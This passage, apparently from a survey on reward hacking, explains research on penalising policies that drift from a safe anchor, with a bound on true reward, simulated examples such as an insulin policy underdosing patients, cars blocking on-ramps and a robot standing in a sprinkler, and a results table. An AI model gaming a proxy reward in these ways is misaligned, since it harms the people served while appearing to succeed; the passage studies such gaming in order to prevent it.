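Small changes in behavior can also add up to a very different result. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) simulated a system that gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The proxy reward put too much weight on saving money, so the policy learned to give slightly less insulin than the anchor at each step. Each choice looked normal, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

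Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize a difference in occupancy, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r when the anchor is acting. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the anchor, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proxy can be written as r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can't raise the average error by more than √((1 − r²)χ²). With r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, the error can add at most 1.2 standard deviations to the proxy. If the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations, the true reward must therefore rise by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation.

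Designers need to know r to use this bound, and they can't measure r without some access to the true reward. The theorem also doesn't show that a policy with a positive bound exists. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general guarantee of this kind.

The penalties were tested in five simulations. In one, self-driving cars had to shorten everyone's commute, but the proxy rewarded average speed, so the cars learned to block on-ramps to keep the highway clear. In another, a gridworld, a robot had to water tomatoes but could also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made every plant look watered. A third involved a chatbot and used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

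These are median true rewards over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. The chatbot replies only once, so it has no separate occupancy result.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
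| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse caused by optimizing the proxy alone. In the glucose task, action penalties left the policy no better than the anchor, while occupancy penalties brought it close to a policy trained on the true reward. Switching from KL to χ² mattered less, except in the gridworld. The chatbot's improvement from 16.81 to 16.94 is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

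Choosing the best penalty strength for each method required the true reward, which real designers don't have. Occupancy and χ² penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess should do less harm. But occupancy is harder to measure, because it requires training another network to distinguish the policy's situations from the anchor's, and the penalty is only as accurate as that network's estimates. The extra work may be worthwhile for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, because their actions affect the situations they face later.

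*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy but uses robust optimization, which optimizes a policy for the worst case in a set of possibilities. This approach can be too cautious. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a standard robust method that maximized the worst-case reward reached a peak gold score of only 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO.
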